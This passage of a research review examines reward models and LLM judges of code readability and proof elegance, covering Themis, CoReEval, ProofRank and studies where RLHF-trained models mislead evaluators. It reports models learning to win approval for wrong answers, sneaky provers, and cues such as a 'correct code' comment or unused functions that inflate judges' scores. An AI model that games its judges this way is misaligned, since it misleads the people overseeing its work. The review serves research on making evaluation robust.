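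One variant of the reward had a stricter correctness gate than the version in the table. The helpful role earned the verifier's score only for correct solutions, and the sneaky role only for incorrect ones. Any other solution got a fixed penalty. Later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool under this variant. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognize the role from surface features without learning to find errors. They didn't tune this version as carefully, so the comparison isn't conclusive. If they are right, anyone designing a correctness gate needs to train the judge on incorrect work that is as polished as the correct work.

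The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover did well on the problems but its solutions were hard to follow. It is unclear how well the method would work for a large code change or a research proof, because it depends on known answers and grade-school math is unusually easy to check.

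### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the reward is modeled on the judgments of people who can't check everything. They trained small models on two tasks: choosing between two answers to a question about a long passage and arguing for the choice, and writing programs for contest-style problems.

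For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on human judgments of arguments about such passages. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because evaluators in a pilot had written only about 2.4 simple tests each. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

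After training, people judged 250 outputs from each model without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Incorrect outputs approved, before and after | Wrong verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
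| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' true correctness barely changed. In one of the question experiments, people's judgments were worse than chance. If half of the programs are correct and people approve 80% of the correct ones, the share of approved programs that are wrong rises from 27% to 37%, even though the higher approval rate makes the model look better.

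On the questions, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and seemed better supported, so people were more willing to believe them. But its incorrect programs became less readable, with fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. Evaluators struggled to follow the logic and relied on a few tests of their own, which these programs often passed. If anything, the programming result suggests that a reward for readability would have helped evaluators find the errors. It is not evidence that attractive code misleads people.

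Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is compatible with the unreadable math solutions, since a correctness reward neither favors mistakes that look right nor keeps correct work readable.

Both training experiments used models that are now old. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, and Kirchner and colleagues used the GPT-4 family. Today's models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, but the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so the size of these effects may be different now. The evaluators were also not the experts whom a developer would most want to imitate. Ten students evaluated the programs, and nine of them judged less accurately after the model was trained.

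### When clarity helps people check

Clarity helps when it lets readers compare things that should match, such as a variable's name and its use, or a written step and its arithmetic. A confident tone doesn't give them anything to compare. Good names and well-explained steps don't help readers who take them as proof and don't check further.

Much of this depends on how much time people have. People had to judge the dot patterns quickly, the crowdworkers had a few minutes at most, and the question-answering evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Under that kind of time pressure, people easily judge by appearance instead of checking. Maintainers who spend 40 hours on a FrontierCode task should be much harder to mislead, although none of these experiments tested experts with that much time. Collecting thousands of quick preferences, even from excellent programmers,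 is closer to the conditions in which people were misled.

A developer can measure how a clarity reward has affected reviewers' accuracy by having them judge correct and incorrect outputs from before and after training. The developer needs about 350 incorrect outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 40%, but only about 110 if the rise is as large as the one in the programming experiment. Such a test is much cheaper than timing maintenance work. The incorrect outputs should include some from a model trained to deceive, because reviewers who catch ordinary mistakes may still miss errors that training has made hard to see.

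## Tests of reward models and language-model judges

Before training a model against a reward model or an LLM judge, a developer should find out how closely its scores follow expert opinion. One common test uses preference pairs the judge hasn't seen. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the item people preferred, so guessing gets 50%. Another test correlates the judge's scores with human ratings of many separate items. Researchers can also change an item's style but not its substance, and see whether the score changes.

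A formula links accuracy and correlation. If scores and ratings follow bell curves and correlate at *ρ*, the judge orders a random pair of items as people do with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.25 therefore means about 58% accuracy on random pairs, 0.54 means 68% and 0.93 means 88%.

A judge can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, if the better version of a program usually has more comments, a judge that only counts comments will score well on preference pairs. It will fail a test that adds pointless comments to a program, because it will then rate the program higher.

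### Preference pairs from accepted changes

Paul and colleagues built a training set and a benchmark for their Themis reward models, mostly to cover qualities other than correctness. The five criteria are correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability. They collected preferences from GitHub in five steps:

1. They searched openly licensed projects for changes to a single file.
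2. They listed search terms for each criterion, such as "dead code" and "simplify" for maintainability, and used the results to train classifiers that found more changes of the same kind.
3. They kept changes that a reputable project had merged and nobody had reverted.
4. They used the consensus of several language models to remove changes with mixed or unclear purposes.
5. A language model wrote an instruction that the code could plausibly answer.

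The new version became the preferred answer and the old version the rejected one. A little over a third of the training pairs came from such changes. The rest came from sources such as programming contests, code-search data and programs with deliberately inserted bugs.

The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Of these, 1,499 concern readability and maintainability, and 1,371 of those come from accepted changes. The changes used for training are older than those used for testing and come from different projects. The original training data of the Qwen3 models on which Themis is built may still include some of the test code.

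Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) \;-\; \lambda \log p(y_c) \;+\; \mu\,(r_c + r_r)^2$$

Here *r<sub>c</sub>* and *r<sub>r</sub>* are the scores of the preferred and rejected code, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second trains the model to generate the preferred code *y<sub>c</sub>* by raising the probability it assigns to that code. This limits how far the model's internal representations drift while it learns to score.

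The third part keeps the scores near zero. Scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have the same Bradley–Terry loss (0.31) as scores of 10.5 and 9.5, because the gap is the same, but the third part is 0 for the first pair and 400*μ* for the second. The published formula gives this part the opposite sign, which is presumably a misprint because it would reward extreme scores. Accuracy fell when Paul and colleagues tried larger values of *μ*.

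The table compares Themis with some of the other reward models they tested.

| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on readability and maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis, largest | 32 billion | 94.3% | 87.6% |
| Themis, mid-sized | 8 billion | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Themis, smallest | 0.6 billion | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Athene-RM | 70 billion | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 87.3% | 75.1% |
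| AceMath-RM | 72 billion | 84.8% | 59.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 56.7% | 50.8% |
| AceCodeRM | 32 billion | 73.7% | 46.4% |

Several older models were close to chance on maintainability, including AceCodeRM, a model built for code. The smallest Themis model beat all the others on this criterion, so the right training data mattered more than size. Four models that write their scores as text got only 12% to 27%. Paul and colleagues blame the coarseness of such scores, which presumably produced many ties.

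They also removed parts of the training recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model to see what each contributed.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Readability and maintainability | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, with a prompt naming one criterion | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| Same model, with a prompt listing every criterion | 82.5% | 88.2% |
| No criterion prompts | 82.1% | 87.9% |
| Bradley–Terry loss only | 82.6% | 87.2% |
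| Bradley–Terry loss only, and no earlier training on general preferences | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| Trained only on maintainability pairs | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Trained only on correctness pairs | 62.3% | 78.6% |
| Single-criterion models merged into one | 62.4% | 77.1% |

Training on all five criteria made the model much better at judging maintainability. Paul and colleagues conclude that the criteria reinforce one another, which is plausible, since a cleaner version of a program often fixes a bug too. But the model trained only on maintainability pairs was also right on 76.6% of the correctness pairs, a higher share than on the maintainability pairs. The correctness pairs may be easier, or the model may have partly learned to recognize revised code, whatever the reason for the revision.

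For a harder test, Paul and colleagues used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered to fool a judge. Averaged over C++, Java and Python, the largest Themis model chose the correct program 82% of the time, the 8-billion-parameter model 73% and the smallest 52%. Athene-RM got 53%, although its accuracy on the ordinary correctness pairs was 88%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on programs that a model has optimized for a high score. The altered pairs test only correctness, so they don't show how easily a model could fool Themis about maintainability.

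### What an accepted change shows about taste

An accepted change is good evidence in one respect, because the people who made and merged it knew the project and many of them would have to keep working with the result. Their decision was a more serious commitment than choosing the better of two snippets in a survey.

A merged change is weak evidence that experts in general would prefer the new version. A maintainer can merge a change without thinking it is much better than the old code, and contributors who liked the old version may never have seen the change. Some changes bring code into line with one project's conventions, and another project might reject them. Because each pair of versions involves only one file, a model can learn little from the data about how files should fit together.

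The benchmark also partly measures agreement with other language models, because language models filtered the changes by deciding which were clear improvements. The filtering probably removed many of the close calls, on which experts' tastes differ most. The remaining comparisons are likely to be easier than choosing among 16 correct answers to the same prompt.

Mislabeled pairs also mean that Themis's 87.6% score can differ from its agreement with experts. Suppose that experts would prefer the old version in 10% of the pairs. If Themis's errors included all of those pairs, it would agree with the experts 97.6% of the time. If it instead reproduced all of the mislabeled choices and made its errors elsewhere, it would agree with them only 77.6% of the time. The second case is a concern because the training labels come from the same process as the test labels.

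Two baselines would help interpret the result. One always picks the shorter version, since changes meant to improve code generally shorten it. The other uses changes that a project later reverted, to check whether the reward model scores the newer version higher regardless of quality. A panel of maintainers could also compare a sample of the pairs without knowing which version came first. With 200 pairs and a true agreement rate of about 90%, the estimated rate would be accurate to within about four percentage points.

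### Agreement with human ratings

LLM judges have done much worse in direct comparisons with human ratings of readability. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoReEval, a benchmark in which ten language models scored 656 code snippets from 0 to 20. The snippets came from three older datasets with human ratings. The models' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips. These correlations correspond to picking the snippet that humans rated higher in about 58%, 51% and 50% of random pairs.

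The models also rated 65% of the snippets as readable, while people rated 44% that way. Higher scores alone do little harm in GRPO if every answer's score rises equally. The weak correlations are more serious because they mean that the models ranked the snippets differently from people.

The CoReEval figures probably make LLM judges look worse than they are. Six of the ten models had only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Combining datasets also seems to have lowered the correlations. A formula-based readability model by Scalabrino and colleagues had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with human judgments on CoReEval's Java code. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) tested the same model on each of the three datasets separately and found correlations between 0.59 and 0.69. The model had an advantage because it was developed on data of this kind,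 but the difference is still large.

Wang and Barr also tested newer LLM judges with the best simple prompt from CoReEval. They averaged three scores for each snippet and calculated rank correlations for each of six datasets. The table also shows how well simply counting statements does, with fewer statements treated as more readable.

| Human ratings | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fewer statements |
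|---|---|---|---|
| Buse and Weimer, students, 100 snippets | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Scalabrino, students, 200 methods | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Dorn, developers, 360 snippets | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| JetBrains, reviewers, 119 snippets | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Schnappinger, professionals, 304 classes | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Wang and Barr, developers, 17 programs | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

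GPT-6.1 Sol's average correlation of 0.54 puts it roughly as close to the consensus as one human rater. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* reports that in earlier studies, one person's ratings correlated with the average rating at about 0.5. But on Buse and Weimer's snippets, GPT-6.1 Sol reached only 0.21, while the average student reached 0.55. Noise in the ratings can't explain that gap, because the average of 120 students is very stable.

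GPT-6.1 Sol agreed more with the professionals than with the students, which is encouraging for developers who want their models to imitate maintainers. But the professionals rated whole classes, which vary in size much more than three-statement snippets do. Counting statements predicted their ratings better than DeepSeek did, so some of the models' apparent skill in judging maintainability may be a preference for small classes.

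One student-rated snippet shows that a judge can notice faults but barely lower its score for them. The snippet's three statements select a row in a table, fetch a program from it and build a pop-up menu. The variable name `p` is uninformative, the arguments include unexplained numbers and true-or-false values, and the last line is 116 characters long. Students gave the snippet an average of 2.6 out of 5, which put it in the bottom sixth of the dataset. GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned all of these faults in its explanation but still gave the snippet 18 out of 20. A developer who checked only the explanations would think the judge was working well.

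Wang and Barr's own model is much simpler and does better. It is a linear formula with 11 features, including the number of operators per line, the length of the longest line and how improbable the names are under a small language model. When they fitted the formula to five datasets and tested it on the sixth, the average correlation was 0.64. They had used all six datasets to choose the features, so the test wasn't fully independent.

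Human inconsistency also limits how well any judge can predict an individual's taste. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations it examined were self-contradictory. It also found that a language model shown a few examples of a developer's ratings did worse than an older feature-based model.

### Edits that should or should not change the score

During training, the judge will compare solutions to the same task, so correlation across unrelated programs isn't quite the right test. Wang and Barr came closer by making 200 Java and Python classes harder to read in 13 ways, such as shortening names, removing comments, squeezing the layout and inserting unrelated code. They checked whether each judge scored the damaged version lower than the original.

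GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 95.5% of the Java changes and 92.7% of the Python changes. Its lowest score was 75%, on confusing expressions in Java, such as ordinary numbers rewritten in hexadecimal or conditions turned around. These results are much better than its correlations with human ratings, partly because the damage was usually obvious. Wang and Barr also say this, and add that human-rated benchmarks require a judge to rank subtler differences.

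A high score on this test also doesn't show that a judge rates code for the right reasons. A judge that only counted comments would give a lower rating whenever an edit removed them. To rule that out, researchers also need edits that add a stylistic feature the judge may be using as a proxy for quality, such as comments, without improving the code.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, made such edits to see whether they changed LLM judges' verdicts on correctness. They took 200 contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed all comments, then added misleading cues that left the program's behavior unchanged. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python:

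| Edit | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| Eight unused functions added | 89.3% | 53.4% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 68.8% | 23.5% |

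Most of these cues raised or lowered the judge's approval rate for correct and incorrect programs alike, but had less effect on its ability to tell them apart. This is still a problem in training, where an answer with the cue is compared against answers without it. A model could learn to write "correct code" at the top of every program long before it learned to write better programs.

All six judges were vulnerable, and larger models weren't consistently more robust. The "correct code" comment raised Llama 3.1 70B's approval of incorrect Python programs from 17% to 42%. Comments describing the wrong task cut GPT-4o's approval of correct Java programs from 87% to 60%. A maintainer would be right to object to a false comment, but the judges had to decide whether the program was correct, and a false comment doesn't change that.

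The effect of random names is odd because they make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may take long names as a sign of sophistication. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, lowered its readability score for 99% of the Java changes that damaged names. The newer model may be a better judge, or the difference may come from asking about readability instead of correctness. Neither study asked the same judge both questions.

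The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) had judges choose between a good and a bad answer, and added cues to the prompt while leaving both answers unchanged. The cues included the order of the answers, claims of authority and hints that one answer was a refined version. Accuracy rose when a cue favored the good answer and fell when it favored the bad one. The largest drop for a GPT-based judge came from distracting text, which cut its accuracy at judging unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

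A model in training usually can't edit the judge's instructions, but it can put similar claims in its own answer. Averaging repeated judgments won't remove such biases, because every repeat shares them. Random variation seems to be a smaller problem. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), 9% to 15% of the tests gave different scores when the researchers repeated them.

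### Length, format and vagueness in general text

Researchers first studied many of these biases in chatbots. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human preferences raised rewards largely by making answers longer, and, as Kadam recounts, they traced the effect to the reward models. In some of their experiments, a reward based only on length produced most of the improvement that a full reward model did. The models are old, but the experiment is still a useful check, because an expensive judge adds little if a length-only reward does nearly as well.

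Length can bias judgments of code in either direction. People tend to rate shorter programs as more readable, but adding unused functions to a program made Gemini more likely to judge it correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a code judge has the same length bias as a chatbot judge.

Length is hard to study from existing answers because long answers often contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses rewritten answers to separate length from useful information. It also covers jargon, flattery, vagueness and structure such as lists. For jargon, a language model first rewrites an answer with more technical terms, then rewrites the result in plain language. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other, so incidental changes such as corrected typos are likely to affect both versions.

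In the vagueness test, the first rewrite touches on many related topics without explaining any of them, while the second goes deeper into the most relevant one. The instructions for the second ask for about the same length, because otherwise a preference for the vague version could just be a preference for longer or shorter answers. Preference models chose the version with more of the tested feature in over 60% of the comparisons, and their choices conflicted with people's about 40% of the time.

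The same method would work for code. A language model could add comments that repeat what each line does, then remove them, and the developer could measure how the score changes. This would cost far less than a new set of expert ratings, although experts would still have to confirm that the added comments were useless.

WritingPreferenceBench (2025) controls for correctness by selecting pairs of creative texts that are factually sound and similar in length. It has 1,800 human-labeled pairs in English and Chinese. Standard reward models, which output a score directly, averaged 52.7% accuracy and LLM judges averaged 53.9%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%.

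This is the opposite of the Themis result, in which models that wrote out their judgments often did worst. The format probably explains some of the difference, because Paul and colleagues had those models score one program at a time, which makes ties likely. Stories and poems are also very different from proofs and software, and research on judges of proofs must also address the difficulty of checking correctness. Still, the benchmark suggests that much of a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs can come from differences in errors and length, and that little may remain once those are equal.

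### What reduces the biases

The simplest remedy is to control for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted an LLM judge's choices from the models being compared, the difficulty of the prompt and the difference in length. They used it to calculate what the judge would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. With this correction, the correlation between the judge's ranking of chatbots and a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But ranking chatbots is much easier than ranking individual answers, and correcting for length didn't stop overoptimization in the 2024 preference-training experiments.

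Themis, which was trained throughout on prompts that name one criterion, was about four percentage points more accurate on maintainability with such prompts than without them. Giving criteria to an ordinary LLM judge helped much less on CoReEval. Ouédraogo and colleagues gave the judge six aspects of readability that developers had identified as important, including nesting, length and a clear goal. The share of explanations for ordinary Java code that mentioned nesting rose from 12% to 85%, but the average error over all the code went from 0.98 to 1.00 on a five-point scale. Error on Java test code fell from 0.88 to 0.84. More elaborate prompts, such as simulated panels of experts, increased the error.

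Another approach is to train the judge on counterfactual pairs, in which the rejected answer has more of the misleading feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, this reduced the share of the judge's choices that conflicted with human preferences from about 39% to 33%. It also reduced the average gap between how often models and people favored the feature from about 20 percentage points to 10, without lowering accuracy on a general benchmark. However, the method covers only the features that a developer thinks to include, and a model in training may find others.

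Asking a judge to write test cases before deciding had mixed results. For Gemini on Python, it cut the average effect of the cues from 8.4 percentage points to 4.1 on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Overall accuracy on the unedited programs fell from 72% to 67%. If the code can run, real tests are usually a better way to check correctness.

For judges that compare pairs, Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the two answers and reporting how much irrelevant cues change the verdict. A developer can also calibrate a judge against human raters, as Kadam did with two judges. The calibration set should include outputs from late in training, because a judge that agreed with experts about the model's early code may not agree with them about code the model writes after training on that judge's verdicts.

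## Comparisons of elegance and correctness in machine-written proofs

A developer can usually run code before asking a judge about its quality. Most written proofs can't be tested this way, so anyone who rates a proof's elegance must also check whether it is correct. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) assessed elegance and correctness separately with ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 hard high-school competition problems. Each problem has a known final answer, which makes mistakes easier to catch, but the model must also write a full proof.

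### Five measures of a proof

ProofRank has five measures, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, does the judging for all of them.

| Measure | What a high rating means | How the judge is used |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Little of the text could go without loss | It shortens the proof, and a program compares the word counts |
| Computational ease | The proof avoids long calculations and case checks | It picks the better of two proofs |
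| Cognitive simplicity | The ideas are easy to follow | It picks the better of two proofs |
| Diversity | Four attempts at a problem use different methods | It groups the correct attempts by method |
| Adaptivity | The model can use a method that the user names | It checks that a correct proof really relies on that method |

Of the five scales, Petrov and colleagues think adaptivity is the only one on which a high rating is better for everyone. On the other four, they think the better end depends on the reader.

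The conciseness score is the compressibility ratio

$$C(p) = \frac{|p|}{|\tilde p|}$$

where |*p*| is the number of words in the proof and |*p̃*| is the number left after the judge has shortened it as much as it can without changing the argument. A proof with nothing to cut scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Two Gemini models solved one geometry problem by the same route, one in 491 words and the other in 987. Suppose the judge cuts both to 330 words. The ratios are then 1.49 and 2.99. The gap is (2.99 − 1.49)/2.99, or 50% of the larger ratio. ProofRank declares a tie if the gap is 10% or less, so here the shorter proof wins.

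A longer proof can also count as more concise than a shorter one. If the judge can cut a 900-word proof only to 600 words but can cut a 500-word proof to 200, the ratios are 1.5 and 2.5. The 900-word proof has the lower ratio because most of its length is needed for its argument.

Bradley–Terry models turn the comparisons into ratings centered on 1,200. With a 400-point lead, the higher-rated model wins about 73% of the time. Two proofs are compared only if both pass a correctness gate, in which the judge checks the final answer and then looks for missing steps. Petrov and colleagues estimate from a sample of 200 solutions that the gate was right 93.5% of the time.

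### What human judges made of elegance

Three of the researchers compared pairs of proofs on conciseness, computational ease, cognitive simplicity, insightfulness and elegance. An outside annotator with International Mathematical Olympiad-level experience repeated 22 of the comparisons on each quality. Agreement between two people was 100% if they had the same preference, 50% if only one of them called a tie, and 0% if they had opposite preferences, so guessing would score about 50%.

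| Quality | Agreement among the researchers | Agreement with the outside annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| Computational ease | 83.9% | 86.4% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.1% | 81.8% |
| Insightfulness | 87.0% | 81.8% |
| Elegance | 89.0% | 72.7% |

The researchers agreed with each other more about elegance than about anything else, but agreement on elegance also fell the most when the outsider joined. The researchers knew each other and had discussed the project, so they may have developed similar tastes. With only 22 pairs, the drop could also be due to chance. Petrov and colleagues left elegance and insightfulness out of the ratings.

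Even 72.7% is high, considering how weakly mathematicians seem to agree about beauty. The instructions probably helped, because they defined an elegant proof as one with a clever trick, a symmetry or a shortcut that avoids heavy calculation, and an inelegant one as brute force. Elegance had a correlation of 0.51 with computational ease, but the definition guarantees some of that. The result therefore doesn't show that computational ease would match what mathematicians call elegant when they aren't given a definition.

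Conciseness is a poor substitute for elegance, as one problem shows. The task is to find the maximum number of rooks that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 board so that none attacks four others, where a rook attacks the nearest rook in each direction. One model's proof starts from the fact that every rook must be the first or last in its row or column. So from any interior rook, all the cells in at least one direction are empty, including the border cell at the end. No two interior rooks can correspond to the same empty border cell in this way. There are therefore at least as many empty border cells as interior rooks, so the total number of rooks can't exceed the number of border cells, which is 4 × 2025 − 4 = 8,096. Filling the border with rooks reaches that number.

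Another model proved the same bound in fewer words, using overlapping sets of rooks and more bookkeeping. Both annotators found the border-cell proof more verbose, but also more elegant and more insightful.

Because the annotators agreed only weakly on conciseness, the compressibility ratio is also limited as a measure of expert opinion. It matched their choices 59.9% of the time, compared with 42.3% for preferring the shorter proof. Petrov and colleagues point out that proofs are wordy in different places and that readers mind different kinds of padding. The ratio's fixed formula makes the measurement repeatable, but experts may not share an opinion for it to match.

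The judge did better on the other two proof-level measures, agreeing with the researchers 82.1% of the time on computational ease and 85.3% on cognitive simplicity. When it scored each proof separately on a scale from 0 to 10, agreement fell to about 66% on both measures, which is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of scores.

### Quality and accuracy across models

Petrov and colleagues rated 13 models. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems on which a model's proof passed the gate.

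| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
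| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The three most accurate models have the top rating on every measure except diversity. Over all 13 models, though, the rank correlation between accuracy and quality is only 0.2 to 0.4 for every measure except adaptivity, where it is 0.89, largely because only correct attempts count towards adaptivity. The other correlations are low because of models like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is fairly accurate but writes proofs about 3.5 times as long as necessary. Qwen3.5-397B is the least accurate of the 13 but often finds a neat idea where other models work through coordinates.

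Petrov and colleagues conclude that the measures capture something accuracy doesn't. That is plausible, but 13 models are too few to establish how weak the link between the measures and accuracy is. A correlation of 0.3 in a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7.

The correlations also compare different models, but a developer using GRPO needs to know whether, among one model's proofs of the same problem, the more elegant ones are more likely to be correct. The main ratings can't show that because they include only correct proofs.

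### Letting wrong proofs in

Petrov and colleagues then removed the correctness gate and compared all the proofs, right or wrong. They left out adaptivity, which makes no sense without correctness. Ratings fell for the five most accurate models in 18 of 20 cases (five models on four measures) and rose for the other eight in 26 of 32. These counts reflect a single finding, because the ratings are relative and some must fall when others rise.

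In a separate run they admitted every proof with the right final answer, even if it skipped steps. These are the ratings for computational ease under all three rules:

| Model | Right answer and no missing steps | Right answer only | All proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1609 | 1354 | 1233 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1566 | 1386 | 1311 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1636 | 1416 | 1335 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 1151 | 1190 | 1477 |
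| Grok 4.1 Fast | 990 | 1249 | 1305 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1414 | 1514 | 1473 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rating implies that it beats Step 3.5 Flash in about 76% of comparisons with the full gate and about 35% without it, although GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs are the same in both cases. Step 3.5 Flash fails about two-thirds of the problems, and Petrov and colleagues found that its incorrect solutions often consist of a high-level argument that doesn't work. Such an argument has few calculations because it leaves out the hard part.

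This is the clearest evidence so far that a reward for simplicity can favor wrong work. It covers computational ease, conciseness and cognitive simplicity, but not elegance itself, because nobody rated the wrong proofs for elegance. However, Petrov and colleagues report that models often write elegant-looking proofs when they fail to solve a problem, and their definition of elegance overlaps with computational ease.

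Checking only the final answer fixes part of the problem. Most of the rating changes were smaller with that check than with none, but nearly all went in the same direction. A developer who rewards both a correct answer and a simple proof would still favor proofs that leave out the difficult step.

### Graders that score correctness only

A better correctness check has to evaluate the argument. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built such a check, ProofGrader, in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. It scores proofs from 0 to 7, as competition judges do. They tested it against expert scores for 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems.

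ProofGrader grades proofs using a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for one problem about polynomials gives one point for reducing it to a simpler case, two for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of *x*, two for deducing that a third polynomial has two neighboring zero coefficients, and two for proving that such a polynomial can't have roots that are all real and distinct. The scheme deducts points for gaps but gives none for clarity or elegance, so a clumsy proof can earn all 7 points.

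The scheme makes a big difference. With no reference material, all six models that Ma and colleagues tried as graders overrated proofs, by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 points. For OpenAI's o3, the overrating fell from 0.9 points to almost nothing when it had both the solution and the scheme. This fits the idea that a plausible proof can persuade a judge who has nothing to compare it with.

The final ProofGrader averages several gradings and differs from the experts' scores by 0.93 points on average. The proofs it chose as the best of 16 earned an average of 4.14 points from experts. Proofs chosen by a grader that only labeled them correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and those chosen using the experts' own scores averaged 4.62. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

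Correctness is harder to judge in research mathematics, where no marking scheme exists. The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have not published, and experts referee the results. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes how researchers built a test for automated graders, starting with 39 of these refereed solutions from four systems. They dropped one system because its proofs had so many errors, which left roughly 30 solutions, and kept the 16 on which the referees agreed. A correctness gate for research proofs would therefore have to learn from experts who often disagree about whether a proof is correct.

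### What it costs to ask for brevity

Petrov and colleagues also reran 11 of the models with prompts that asked for a particular style.

| Request | Median change in the rating for that quality | Median change in accuracy, in points | Largest drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler ideas | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
| More sophisticated ideas | −262 | −1.1 | 11.8 |
| Less computation | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
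| More computation | −181 | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Brevity, mild | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Brevity, strong | +1,114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |

Brevity was by far the easiest quality to achieve, but it reduced correctness the most. Proofs written to be brief left out important steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model, had the largest drop in correctness, at 31.7 points.

Some of the 10.9 points may be due to something other than brevity. The strong prompt left out most of the standard prompt's instructions, including the ones to show all computation steps and keep the proof self-contained. The published prompt for the completeness check is written as if the model had received both. The mild prompt kept them, so its 5.5 points are probably a fairer estimate of brevity's effect. "Accuracy" here also includes completeness, so a terse proof may count as a failure even if an expert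 could easily fill in the gaps.

The loss of accuracy varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4 gained 1,170 points of conciseness from the mild prompt and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13.4 points whether the prompt asked for more computation or less, so the style can't fully explain its losses.

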